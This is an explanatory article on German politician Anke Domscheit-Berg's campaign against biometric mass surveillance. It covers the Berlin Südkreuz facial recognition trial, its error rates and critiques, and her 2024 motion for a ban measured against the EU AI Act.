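# Anke Domscheit-Berg's campaign against facial recognition and biometric mass surveillance

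## Who Domscheit-Berg is and how facial recognition in public works

Anke Domscheit-Berg (born 1968) is a German digital-rights activist who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for the party The Left from October 2017 to March 2025. In March 2024 she put forward a motion in parliament calling for a legal ban on automated facial recognition in public places. Such facial recognition is a form of remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, without their participation, by comparing their face, gait, voice or other bodily traits with stored data. The Federal Police tested the technology at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. Campaigners use the term biometric mass surveillance when such a system captures everyone in a place, whether or not the police suspect them of anything.

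### Career

Domscheit-Berg grew up in East Germany, studied business after reunification and worked as a consultant at Accenture and McKinsey, then as a lobbyist for Microsoft in Germany from 2008 to 2011. In those years she campaigned on women in management and open government. She co-founded a network that wanted public bodies to publish their data in machine-readable form for anyone to reuse, except for personal or security-related data.

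She belonged to the Greens before joining the Pirate Party, a small party built around internet freedoms, in May 2012. She chaired its Brandenburg branch for about a year and left the party in September 2014. The Left gave her third place on its Brandenburg list for the 2017 election, although she was not a member, and she entered the Bundestag through that list. She joined The Left in 2021 and won a second term that autumn. In parliament she led the party's work on the digital affairs committee and was a deputy member of the commission of inquiry into artificial intelligence. Near the end of her second term, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung vom 29. Januar 2025* (2025) still listed her as The Left's full member of the digital committee, with Petra Sitte as its deputy member.

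She did not stand again in 2025. Her exit interview with the computer magazine c't, heise online's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, has digital sovereignty (roughly, a state's ability to run its computer systems without depending on a few foreign suppliers) in its headline. The magazine singled out her questions about open-source software and the government's contacts with SAP and Microsoft. A search turned up no statement by her on biometric identification after March 2025, so her known position is the one she held in office.

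### What an opposition member can do

The Left was in opposition throughout her time in the Bundestag. An opposition member can put a position on the record in debates, help to table motions and, together with her parliamentary group, send the government written questions. In committee, she can question ministers and officials and argue over the wording of bills, but seats are allocated by party strength, so the governing coalition normally wins votes there, as it does in the full chamber.

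A motion (*Antrag*) asks the Bundestag to adopt a position or to call on the government to act. It is not a bill. For example, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), which The Left tabled a year after Domscheit-Berg's departure, asks parliament to declare that AI carries certain social risks and to make eleven demands of the government, including a public register of every AI application in the federal administration, with its risk assessment. A motion fails if the majority votes against it. If it passes, the government has a political instruction, but police powers do not change until parliament passes a statute.

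A minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*) is a set of written questions from a parliamentary group that the federal government must answer in writing. It needs no majority, which makes it attractive to a small party. The Left kept using it even after the party's standing fell. Its members ended the term with "group" status, which ranks below a full parliamentary group, according to the Bundestag's newspaper, Das Parlament. A minor interpellation cannot stop a programme, and the government has some discretion over how much to disclose.

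### The questions on AI in federal agencies

The Left repeatedly used this instrument to find out where federal bodies were using AI. After a first answer in January 2022, Domscheit-Berg led follow-up questions, and the Bundesregierung, the federal government, replied. She also led the 2023 and 2024 rounds. Sonja Lemke has since taken over, and the Bundesregierung (2025) answered her first round in November 2025. The questioners counted more than 100 AI applications after the 2023 round and more than 200 after the 2024 round, according to a later set of questions printed by the Bundestag.

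In a supplement to its 2023 answer, the Bundesregierung (2023) disclosed that the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) runs a facial recognition system for prosecuting crimes and averting danger. Investigators use it when they have only a picture of an unknown person, who may be a suspect or a victim. A caseworker uploads the picture, the system returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and trained experts check the results in pairs. Cognitec supplies the software under a 2008 contract, and maintenance costs 23,000 euros a year.

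The government had no information about how Cognitec trained the software, which is a trade secret. It wrote that experts verify every result, but that it could evaluate the system's general performance only to a very limited extent because the available data were poorly suited to the purpose. It gave no error rate, although the BKA had acquired the system fifteen years earlier. It still rated the system as a low or minimal risk on the scale of the draft AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence then under negotiation. In the same table, it rated a BKA project to explore the uses and abuses of the image generator Midjourney as "high risk". It is hard to see what method would rank that project as riskier than facial recognition. Lemke and colleagues later objected that federal bodies were still rating their applications as low or minimal risk where the AI Act requires a higher class.

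In 2024 the questioners asked the government to name the risk model it had used. They also repeated a question it had skipped the year before, about what problem each application solves. For the BKA's facial recognition system, the government replied "see purpose of use" (Bundesregierung 2024). The questioners also asked how often the government had briefed parliamentary committees on AI in the security agencies. The government answered that it reports continuously and when the occasion arises, but gave no number.

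The government gave no answer, not even a classified one, to large parts of the questions about police and intelligence services. It sent classified answers to other parts to the parliamentary secretariat, where only authorised people can read them. The government's reasoning has some force. It argued that an adversary who knew the intelligence services' data sources or suppliers could tamper with them, and it relied on a Constitutional Court ruling that exempts plainly secret information from disclosure. Still, a member of parliament can learn that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but has little with which to judge how well it works.

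### Number plates as an earlier case

Domscheit-Berg had already signed a similar set of questions about cars. In *Automatisiertes Kfz-Kennzeichen-Scanning zur Durchsetzung der Diesel-Fahrverbote*, Korte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2019) asked the government 47 questions about a plan to use cameras to enforce city driving bans on older diesel vehicles. Her colleague Jan Korte is listed first and she is second of nine, so the reasoning is the group's, not hers alone.

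The government's bill would let authorities automatically record a vehicle's number plate, an image of the vehicle and its driver, and the place and time, and then check the plate against the federal vehicle register. The cameras would have to record everybody to find the banned diesels. Korte and colleagues cited a 2008 Constitutional Court judgment under which the police may not scan plates without a specific reason or across the whole territory. They doubted that minor traffic offences could justify so much recording. They also expected the cameras to be used for other purposes, and pointed to Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, who had already asked on the radio why cameras that check for diesels should not look for criminals as well.

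The members also asked how often scanners misidentified a vehicle, how often the police had acted on such a mistake, what they had done (questioning, a house search, an arrest), and whether staff had to correct the results. Vendors advertised recognition rates above 95 percent, which still allows up to 500 failures per 10,000 vehicles. The same questions apply to facial recognition, but a face only resembles a stored face to some degree, whereas a correctly read number plate is either on the list or not.

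### From camera image to alert

Facial recognition starts by detecting a face in a camera image. *Gesichtserkennung* (Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber, 2021), a discussion paper from a Bavarian research institute, describes this step as software classifying part of a photo or video as a face. Detection alone does not identify anyone. The software then turns the face into a numerical template, a list of numbers representing its features. One can think of these as measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, but modern systems learn from large collections of photographs which numbers best distinguish one person from another.

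The system then compares the new template with the template of every face on the watch list, the set of stored faces it looks for, and calculates a similarity score for each pair. If a score reaches a threshold that an operator has set beforehand, the system treats the pair as a match and sends an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

The threshold matters because two pictures of the same person are never identical. Light, angle, age and glasses all change the score, so some people on the watch list score low against their own photograph, while some strangers score high because they look like someone on the list. The scores of the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The hit rate is the share of watch-list people passing the camera whom the system recognises. The false alarm rate is the share of people not on the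 watch list whom the system wrongly reports as a match. Raising the threshold lowers both rates and lowering it raises both, so an operator using the same system and cameras can reduce false alarms only by missing more people on the list.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose 20 people on the watch list and 100,000 others walk past the cameras.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wanted people found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
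|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 19 | 500 | 4% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.05% | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| High | 50% | 0.005% | 10 | 5 | 67% |

At the medium setting, the system is right about 99.95 percent of the people who are not on the list, but more than three quarters of its alerts still point to the wrong person because almost no one in a station is on the list. The human check can weed out many of these false alarms, though it takes an officer's attention and sometimes means stopping an innocent passer-by. It does not help find wanted people whom the system missed, because they trigger no alert.

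For the same reason, a single accuracy figure is not much help. Bauer and colleagues report that certain systems are up to 99.97 percent reliable under ideal conditions, but that blurred pictures, faces not turned to the camera and face masks can reduce this. All three are common in stations. The figure alone also doesn't show which kind of error makes up the remainder, or at what threshold.

### One face or a crowd, live or afterwards

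Unlocking a phone with facial recognition is a one-to-one comparison, in which the software checks the face in front of the camera against a single stored face. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, notes that this usually happens voluntarily and on the device itself. Searching a crowd is a one-to-many comparison, and the people in the crowd have not asked to be checked and mostly do not know about it.

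A watch list also multiplies the chances of a false match, so the fact that facial recognition works well on phones is weak evidence that it will work well in stations. If two strangers' faces cross the match threshold once in a million comparisons, a stranger who picks up a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it, because the phone makes only one comparison. A camera system with 1,000 faces on its watch list makes 1,000 comparisons for each passer-by, and the probability that at least one crosses the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1 percent. That makes about 100 false alarms among 100,000 passers-by, or nearly 1,000 if the list has 10,000 faces. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true, but a longer list does produce more false alarms unless the operator raises the threshold.

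To find one wanted person in a crowd, the system must process the face of everyone in view, and AlgorithmWatch bases its objection on this. People who must expect the state to identify them at any moment may stay away from a demonstration, a place of worship or a gay bar. Giving up lawful activities because someone may be watching is known as the chilling effect. The policy brief presents it as a plausible consequence but does not measure it.

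Police can use live identification, which compares faces as the camera films them, to catch someone on the spot. They can also use retrospective identification, which searches recordings or images afterwards, to find out where a person has been or who was at a particular event. The same cameras can often be used for both. AlgorithmWatch reports that many modern cameras have a built-in recognition function, and that one manufacturer, Dallmeier, had sold video systems with such a function to police forces in 19 German cities by 2021.

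The BKA's system is retrospective. The government describes a ranked list of candidates but mentions no threshold, and a ranked list has a top candidate even when the person in the picture is not in the database. Much then depends on the experts who check the list. They have more time than an officer on a platform and far more training. According to the government, a photo examiner takes a course of several months, and a full forensic expert trains for three years. A ban that covered only live identification would not affect this kind of search.

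## The Berlin Südkreuz trial, error rates and discrimination

From 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, the Federal Police searched live video from Berlin's Südkreuz station for the faces of several hundred volunteers. The trial set off a heated argument about whether such surveillance works and is legitimate. *Imminent dystopia?* (Eireiner, 2020) traces that argument through press coverage. Domscheit-Berg entered the Bundestag nearly three months after the trial began.

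### How the police set up the trial

The Interior Ministry, the Federal Police, the BKA and the railway company Deutsche Bahn had agreed to try out automated video analysis at the station. The facial recognition trial used images from Deutsche Bahn's cameras, but the company did not help run it. The police tested three products side by side: AnyVision, Herta Security's BioSurveillance, and a system from OT-Morpho, which changed its name to IDEMIA during the project.

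The government told Martina Renner and colleagues from The Left, who had asked about participation, that 312 volunteers took part in the first phase and 201 in the second, including a few Federal Police staff (Deutscher Bundestag, *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz*, 2018). A figure of 275 also circulates and appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018), which deals with questions from the liberal FDP. The volunteers carried transponders, small radio devices that logged when they passed, so the police had an independent record of who had been there and could tell whom the software had missed.

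In the first six months, the watch list held good photographs of the volunteers. For the second six months, the police replaced these with several images of each person from the station's ordinary surveillance cameras, to test whether the software could recognise people from the poor pictures investigators often have. The equipment, floor markings and rewards for both phases cost about 261,000 euros, including about 13,000 for the volunteers' vouchers and prizes.

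The floor markings were supposed to let other passengers avoid the test area. FIfF, an association of computer professionals concerned with the social effects of their work, disputed on the first day that people could do so in *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017). Protesters at the station explained in Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Protest against the introduction of identificational video surveillance* (2017) that one entrance had biometric cameras and another did not, but the cameras also covered the escalator, so anyone who wanted to avoid them had to take the stairs. The group added that people stand still on an escalator, which makes them easier to recognise.

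### The official results

The police published their final report in October 2018. Ulla Jelpke and colleagues from The Left quoted its main figures in further questions, which the government answered in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018).

| Phase and setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, average of the three products | 68.5% | not given |
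| First phase, products combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Second phase, one product is enough for an alert | over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second phase, all three products must agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% |

If a match from any one product triggers an alert, the combined system finds more of the people on the list but also produces the false alarms of all three. If all three must agree, a false alarm occurs only when they all make the same mistake at once, which almost never happened. The police considered two of the three products ready for practical use. The answers to Renner and Jelpke contain no separate rates for each vendor.

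The government also disclosed the raw counts for the days on which the police had checked the results. The three products raised 4,397 false alarms among about 930,000 people in the first phase (0.47 percent) and 6,760 among about 2.01 million in the second (0.34 percent). The second rate matches the published one, but the first is well below the published 0.67 percent. The government did not explain the gap, which may exist because an average of daily rates can differ from a rate for the whole period.

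In August 2018, while the police were still evaluating the data, the Interior Ministry told Niema Movassat and colleagues, also of The Left, that the trial already supported positive conclusions about the technology's usefulness (Deutscher Bundestag, *Biometrie und Datenschutz nach der EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, 2018). The final report went further and predicted substantial added value for police work. The police argued, among other things, that people watching monitors start to miss details after only 20 minutes.

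This is a reasonable case for some kind of automated help, but the trial measured whether software recognised volunteers, not whether it led to arrests. Ordinary cameras had already helped to solve 1,943 offences on railway property in 2017, by the government's count, and nobody tested how many more facial recognition would have solved. In November 2018 the government declined to endorse the police's conclusions, writing that it was still forming an opinion. The police had not used facial recognition at the station again by the time of SPD Berlin's *Antrag 161/I/2020* (2020).

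### Objections to the method

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, called the results unconvincing and deliberately embellished. Jelpke and colleagues quoted its accusation that the police had manipulated them to look less disastrous. The best evidence for this is the choice of headline figure, the combined system's hit rate of 76.7 percent. That was about eight points above the average for a single product, but a police force would have to buy and run all three products to achieve it, and the government had no estimate of the cost. Because combining products is a legitimate technique and the final report disclosed that it raises the false alarm rate, the choice looks more like flattering presentation than manipulation.

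A more serious objection applies to the second phase, in which the hit rate rose even though poorer pictures should have made recognition harder. Jelpke and colleagues pointed out that the pictures came from the station where the software then had to find the same people, and asked why the police had not used images from elsewhere. The government replied that other stations have similar cameras, so it saw no effect on the result. But similar cameras do not produce the same angles, backgrounds and lighting. The police had also loaded several images of each volunteer, which gives the software more chances to find a close match. For both reasons, the second phase's results probably overstate how well the systems would find someone from a blurred picture taken in another city.

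The volunteers were another weak point. They knew about the cameras, had signed up to be recognised and received rewards, whereas someone on the run has reason to look at the floor or wear a hat. When volunteers asked, the police told them to behave naturally. Jelpke and colleagues asked whether anyone had questioned the volunteers about their motives and behaviour, but the government did not address this in its reply. The police did not systematically measure the effect of scarves and hats, though individual samples suggested to them that these did not fundamentally impair recognition. The government saw no reason to expect different results in real use. This is plausible for false alarms, because they mostly concern ordinary passengers, but much less plausible for the hit rate.

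Most importantly, the trial did not test the human check that was supposed to catch false alarms. The government had said that an officer would compare the two pictures, notice the mistake and leave the passenger alone, but when Jelpke and colleagues asked how well officers had done this, it replied that the trial had not covered it. They also asked whether the check would become less reliable with a longer watch list. The government said no, because an officer compares only two faces however many the database contains. That is true of a single comparison, but a longer list produces more close resemblances, so the officer will face more difficult pairs.

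FIfF had called the study skewed on the day it began. Its criticism therefore concerned the design, and the later figures neither confirm nor refute it.

### What Domscheit-Berg said about the trial

Web searches found no speech, post, interview or press release in which Domscheit-Berg discusses Südkreuz, although her plenary speeches may mention it. It is also unclear whether she co-signed The Left's three sets of questions, because the government's answers name only the first three signatories of each, followed by "further members". The first signatories were Renner, Movassat and Jelpke respectively, with André Hahn and Gökay Akbulut second and third each time.

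Her party membership alone does not show that she criticized the Südkreuz trial. She signed the 2019 questions about number-plate cameras, but she did not sign *Nutzung von Anwendungen der Firma Clearview AI durch Interpol*, a question by Hunko, Dehm and colleagues about a company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. At the protest on the trial's first day, Niklas Schrader spoke for The Left. The criticism of Südkreuz thus came from her colleagues and allied groups, and there is no good basis for attributing it to her.

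### The dispute over the legal basis

The ministry relied on section 27 of the Federal Police Act, which allows the police to use automatic cameras to detect danger at places such as stations. It argued that the volunteers had consented, that a match had no legal consequences and that the police deleted the data within the statutory time limits. It concluded that the trial intruded on fundamental rights only slightly more than ordinary video surveillance does.

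The German Bar Association disagreed. It had warned in 2017 that there was no legal basis for mass face scanning, and its president, Ulrich Schellenberg, discussed the issue in an interview with Kurz (2018). The volunteers' consent is a weak answer to this objection, because the test cameras captured about 26,000 people a day, nearly all of whom had not consented, and the software had to analyse their faces too. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Maja Smoltczyk, also distinguished the technique from conventional video surveillance and warned of an enormous risk of abuse in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2017).

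Movassat and colleagues cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people. The ministry had a stronger argument on this point, replying that the regulation does not cover police work against crime, for which the EU has a separate directive. But its claim that existing law was sufficient applied only to the trial. In its answer to Renner, it conceded that it would have to examine whether regular use required a change to the Federal Police Act.

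### Six hundred false alarms a day

Jelpke and colleagues calculated that the combined system would wrongly report about 600 people a day as wanted, assuming 90,000 passengers and the first phase's false alarm rate of 0.67 percent (90,000 × 0.0067 = 603).

The inputs are less certain. According to the government, 106,000 people pass through the station each day, which would give 710 false alarms, but the test cameras captured only a quarter of these passengers. With 26,000 people a day and the rates from the raw counts, the trial produced roughly 120 false alarms a day in the first phase and 90 in the second. The figure of 600 is a projection that assumes the cameras capture every passenger and uses the worse of the two published rates.

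The police's own projection was even higher. Jelpke and colleagues quoted it as 1,020 false alarms a day for 15 cameras and 15,000 people, with a match by one product enough to trigger an alert. These figures are not quite consistent. If each camera films 15,000 people, a rate of 0.34 percent gives 765 false alarms, and 1,020 would require 20,000 people per camera. Still, the projection highlights an omission in the simpler calculation, since one passenger may walk past several cameras and can trigger a false alarm at each.

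The usefulness of the alerts also depends on how many wanted people pass through the station. Suppose that ten do so in a day, along with 90,000 other people, and that the system recognises 80 percent of the ten. The last row of the table uses the lower hit rate that the police measured when all three products had to report a match.

| False alarm rate | Wanted people found | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are correct |
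|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% (first phase) | 8 | 603 | 1.3% |
| 0.34% (second phase, one product is enough) | 8 | 306 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.00018% (all three must agree) | 6 or 7 | one every six days | 98% |

At a false positive rate of 0.67 percent, an officer would receive an alert about every two and a half minutes around the clock, and about 99 out of 100 alerts would be wrong. This probably also explains a claim by Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, that facial recognition has false positive rates of up to 99 percent. That figure is about right for Südkreuz as a share of alerts, but it would be more than a hundred times too high as a share of passengers.

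The Austrian newspaper Kurier used the rate of 0.1 percent to calculate 179 unjustified police checks a day among 179,000 travellers. The German government counted far fewer travellers, and the calculation assumes that the police stop everyone the software flags. Jelpke and colleagues were more careful and wrote that most of the people affected would have to expect at least an identity check. This is also a guess, since nobody had tested how many false alarms officers would dismiss at their screens.

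The last row supports the strongest reply to the critics. In 2018, the police already had a setting that produced almost no false alarms but missed about a third of the people on the list. Yet the final report leaned towards a combined system with a higher hit rate and probably a higher false alarm rate, which the police expected could significantly improve their chances of finding a wanted person. If critics sought a ban on the grounds of error alone, lawmakers could compromise by permitting only the strict setting. Critics would then have to argue either that the police could not be trusted to keep to it or that the technology is objectionable even when it works.

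The government defended the more permissive setting for emergencies, such as a search for the suspect in a recent or imminent terrorist attack. The first-phase rate, equivalent to about 600 false alarms a day among 90,000 passengers, came from a watch list of 312 people. If each face on the list contributed equally, a list of one would cause about two false alarms a day, and a list of 600 "Gefährder" (people whom the police consider capable of serious political violence), the example used in the final report, would cause around 1,150. The error rate is therefore a weak argument against a brief search for one person and a much stronger one against permanent operation with a long list.

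### Are the errors discriminatory?

Domscheit-Berg's motion, *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024), mentions discrimination only briefly, listing non-discrimination among the fundamental rights that data protection authorities and civil society groups consider at risk. It gives no error rates and does not mention Südkreuz. After she had left parliament, The Left made the more specific claim that error rates are higher for Black people (Deutscher Bundestag, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, 2026).

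Some of the error rates in this debate measure how often software misjudged a person's sex from a photograph, not how often it misidentified the person. Youn (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung*, presented such rates of 1 percent for light-skinned men, 7 percent for light-skinned women, 12 percent for men of colour and 35 percent for women of colour. These figures are good evidence that developers had neglected some groups, but a system can be bad at guessing someone's sex and still be good at telling that person apart from others.

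More direct evidence comes from the US standards agency NIST, which compared many algorithms in 2019. It found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between algorithms and was very small for some of the most accurate. One therefore has to test a particular police system to know whether it discriminates in this way.

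The Federal Police did not test whether error rates at Südkreuz differed by skin colour, so the trial offers no evidence for or against discrimination. Their report listed skin colour among the factors that make special demands on face detection, but they accepted every adult volunteer who regularly used the station and assumed that this would produce a representative sample of passengers. Jelpke and colleagues asked for a breakdown by skin colour and for the false alarm rate among people with darker skin. The government answered that the selection had covered sex, age, glasses and cosmetics. It did not mention skin colour, and referred to another answer in which it said that the algorithms were trade secrets. That was irrelevant, because false alarms can be counted by group without seeing any code.

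A more accurate algorithm would flag fewer people by mistake, but the errors could still fall disproportionately on the same group. Suppose that a tenth of 90,000 daily passengers belong to a group with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, while the rate for everyone else is 0.1 percent. The group then accounts for 45 of 126 daily false alarms, or 36 percent. Cutting both rates to a tenth would reduce the total to fewer than 13 a day, but the group would still account for 36 percent of them.

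The makeup of the watch list can also skew false alarms toward certain groups. Strangers who look alike are usually similar in age, sex and ancestry. If a list consists mainly of young men from one part of the world, most false alarms will involve young men who resemble them, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. A more accurate algorithm or more varied training pictures would reduce the number of people affected but would not remove the skew.

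### From trial to police use

A 2026 Bundestag paper on police surveillance technology still cites the 2018 exchange between Jelpke and the government for the hit rates at Südkreuz. Those rates are a poor guide to current software, and critics who quote 600 false alarms a day as if the figure described a system in 2026 have a weak argument. Supporters cannot infer from better software that a particular installation works well. To judge that, they would need its hit rate with people who do not cooperate, its false alarm rate for each group and the share of false alarms that officers fail to catch.

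The last of these can matter a great deal to the person concerned, even if the software is right about almost everyone else. In Austria, members of parliament asked the interior minister about a man who had become a suspect, allegedly because of a faulty facial match. They also asked what evidence the police had besides the comparison of pictures. *Falsche Beschuldigung aufgrund fehlerhafter Gesichtserkennung* (Karner, 2024) is the minister's reply.

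The German state of Hesse now has a police law that permits live identification, and opponents have challenged it in court. The civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in its *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026) that the law lacks the detailed rules on human oversight and reporting that the AI Act requires. The plaintiffs include board members of an advice centre, who say that the cameras will intimidate clients and keep them away. Lower error rates would not resolve that complaint, because clients who want to keep a visit from the police have as much reason to fear a correct match as a false one.

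## The March 2024 motion for a ban and the Reclaim Your Face campaign

Domscheit-Berg's motion for a ban, dated 19 March 2024, is mainly concerned that people would lose their anonymity in public. It contains no error rates, and her case would stand even if the software never made a mistake. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act six days earlier, and she wanted Germany to be stricter than the Act. The Left tabled the motion as a group, with Domscheit-Berg first among ten named members, so it is the best evidence of her position but not a purely personal statement.

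### The two demands

Domscheit-Berg and colleagues wanted the government to present a bill banning automated remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in public places. They also wanted it to press for an EU-wide moratorium on AI systems that recognise biometric traits at a distance in publicly accessible places, whether live or retrospectively.

The proposed German ban is not limited to the police, so it would also cover a shop or football club that scanned visitors' faces. It is less clear whether it would cover retrospective searches. In their reasoning, the members treat live and retrospective identification alike, but the ban applies to systems "in public places", and they do not explain whether that covers a BKA search that starts with a picture from a suspect's phone.

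The motion also gives no argument for banning emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice. It does not explain why Germany should have a ban and the EU only a moratorium, or how long the moratorium should last. The members may have thought a moratorium was more realistic just after the EU had finished negotiating its law.

### Live identification

The members' first complaint was that the AI Act's ban on live identification has so many exceptions that it is hardly a ban. For example, they wrote, the police may use live identification to locate or identify someone merely suspected of a crime. The published provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, narrows this exception with two conditions that the motion does not mention. The offence must be listed in the Act's Annex II, which includes terrorism, murder and rape but not ordinary theft, and must carry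 a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The Act also allows live identification to search for missing people and certain victims, and to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these exceptions as three narrow options for member states, and police can use them only if their state has its own law allowing it. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives an example of what remains illegal: police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall. On that reading, the police could not permanently scan a station for everyone on a general wanted list.

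Legal commentators disagree about how effective the ban is. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) concludes that the Act failed to ban live identification effectively and still allows broad use. The members' verdict has some expert support, but their example is weak evidence for it. They could have argued more persuasively that even a rare, lawful search requires cameras and software to be in place beforehand, and that this equipment remains afterwards.

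They also distrusted the requirement that a judge approve each search, because the police can obtain approval afterwards and critics have long doubted that judges are an effective check. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, the police must normally obtain approval first. They may start without it only when urgency makes this impossible, and they must then apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

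The members thus presented an emergency rule as if it applied generally. But they also made the Act seem stricter than it is, because approval can come from either a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

### Searches of recordings

The motion's criticism of retrospective identification is better supported. The members objected that the police need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time from stored recordings. The European Commission's *Article 26* confirms this, provided that the search is based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". Other searches for a suspect or convicted offender need approval in advance or within 48 hours.

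If a camera films a demonstrator throwing a bottle, the police can compare his face with a database of stored photographs without approval, because they do not yet know who he is. If they then want to search all the other footage of the march for him, they need approval, because he is now a known suspect. The second search processes the faces of everyone in the crowd. In this case, the search that needs approval captures more bystanders, although the first search does compare the thrower with everyone in the database.

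The members concluded that demonstrators no longer had effective protection. This overstates the problem, because the Act also forbids untargeted searches, requires the police to document each use, and does not let them take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. Still, a search counts as targeted if it is linked to a criminal offence or even to a foreseeable threat of one, and the police can often find such a link at a large demonstration.

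The motion also criticises the Act for not defining where live identification ends and retrospective identification begins. The members warned that, in an extreme case, the police could film a demonstration, wait a very short time and treat the search as retrospective. Article 3(42) of the published Act classes a system as "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification occur without significant delay, and it includes short delays to prevent such circumvention. But it sets no limit in minutes or hours, so the members were right that the boundary is vague.

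They went further and called the distinction itself misleading, since both methods can intrude on fundamental rights to a similar degree. A statement to a parliamentary committee, published by the Bundestag, likewise called the distinction hard to justify and recommended banning both. The best reason for keeping it, given in the Act's Recital 32, is that live identification has immediate effects and leaves little opportunity for further checks. That is a good reason for stricter rules on live use, but it does not make a police search of a whole demonstration harmless if it happens a week later.

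In 2026, the EU postponed the safeguards for retrospective searches. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it moved the start of the high-risk rules for biometrics from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, national law and existing data protection rules must limit these searches. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the amendment added prohibitions concerning AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child abuse material. It did not extend the ban on biometric identification.

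### Bystanders, anonymity and the chilling effect

The members also warned that the systems would capture bystanders who are not suspected of anything and may not notice that they are being identified, and that these people could remain identifiable years later. Whether they do depends on what the operator stores. Software can discard the template of a passer-by who matches no one on the watch list, but the police can compute a new one from the recording as long as it exists.

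The members therefore expected pressure to store more video. Old footage becomes more useful to investigators if they can search it by face, which gives the authorities a reason to install more cameras and keep recordings longer. The members predicted a drastic expansion but offered no evidence of how large it would be. But the AI Act would do little to prevent one, because its rules on retrospective identification limit searches, not the recording or storage of ordinary video.

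The anonymity argument starts from the fact that people in a crowd can be seen but are usually not identified. A police officer may recognise a few of them, but identifying the rest takes effort, most of which automated identification removes. A search after the event can also reveal who stood next to whom or who attended several demonstrations, and more accurate software makes this problem worse.

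Domscheit-Berg and colleagues concluded that remote identification in public would end the right to anonymity there and was incompatible with human dignity. The German constitution makes human dignity inviolable, so the state cannot weigh it against other interests. If Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues are right, not even the hunt for a murderer could justify such identification. They do not show why every use, however brief and targeted, would violate dignity.

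The Left made a more conventional argument in its 2026 successor motion, which the Bundestag published after Domscheit-Berg had left. The party relied on the right to control one's personal data and argued that mass analysis was disproportionate to the security gained. This argument is easier to defend, but it makes a total ban harder to justify, because a court that weighs interests may find some uses proportionate.

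In the 2024 motion, the members also predict that remote identification will "inevitably" have a chilling effect. The Federal Constitutional Court raised a similar concern in its 1983 census judgment, reasoning that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away. The Left pointed out in 2026 that, according to the AI Act's own recitals, live identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling. Recordings could have the same effect, since a demonstrator cannot know whether the police will search them later. But the members did not show how many people would stay away, or whether strict limits on searches would reassure them, so their evidence does not support the word "inevitably".

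They also cited warnings from the EU's data protection authorities, the former UN human rights commissioner and more than 200 non-governmental organisations. The linked statements from the authorities and the commissioner support concern about the technology, but they date from 2021 and so cannot show that the safeguards negotiated later are inadequate.

### Germany's room to go further

The members' most important legal claim, that Germany could adopt stricter rules than the EU's, was correct. They cited only the clause on live identification, but the published Act has a second one for retrospective identification, so their legal basis was stronger than they made it look. They wrote the motion nearly four months before the Act's official publication on 12 July 2024, so the motion's article numbers differ from the final ones.

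| Rule | Article cited in the motion | Article in the published Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification of suspects | 5(1)(d) | 5(1)(h)(iii) and Annex II | February 2025 |
| Approval for live identification | none | 5(3) | February 2025 |
| Approval for retrospective identification | none | 26(10) | December 2027 |
| Stricter national law on live identification | 5(4) | 5(5) | February 2025 |
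| Stricter national law on retrospective identification | none | 26(10) | December 2027 |

The members also endorsed an Austrian objection that rules on police surveillance do not belong in a law that regulates a market. They complained that the Act leaves so much to national governments that the EU will not have uniform rules. Yet their proposed German ban relied on that freedom and would have added to the differences between countries.

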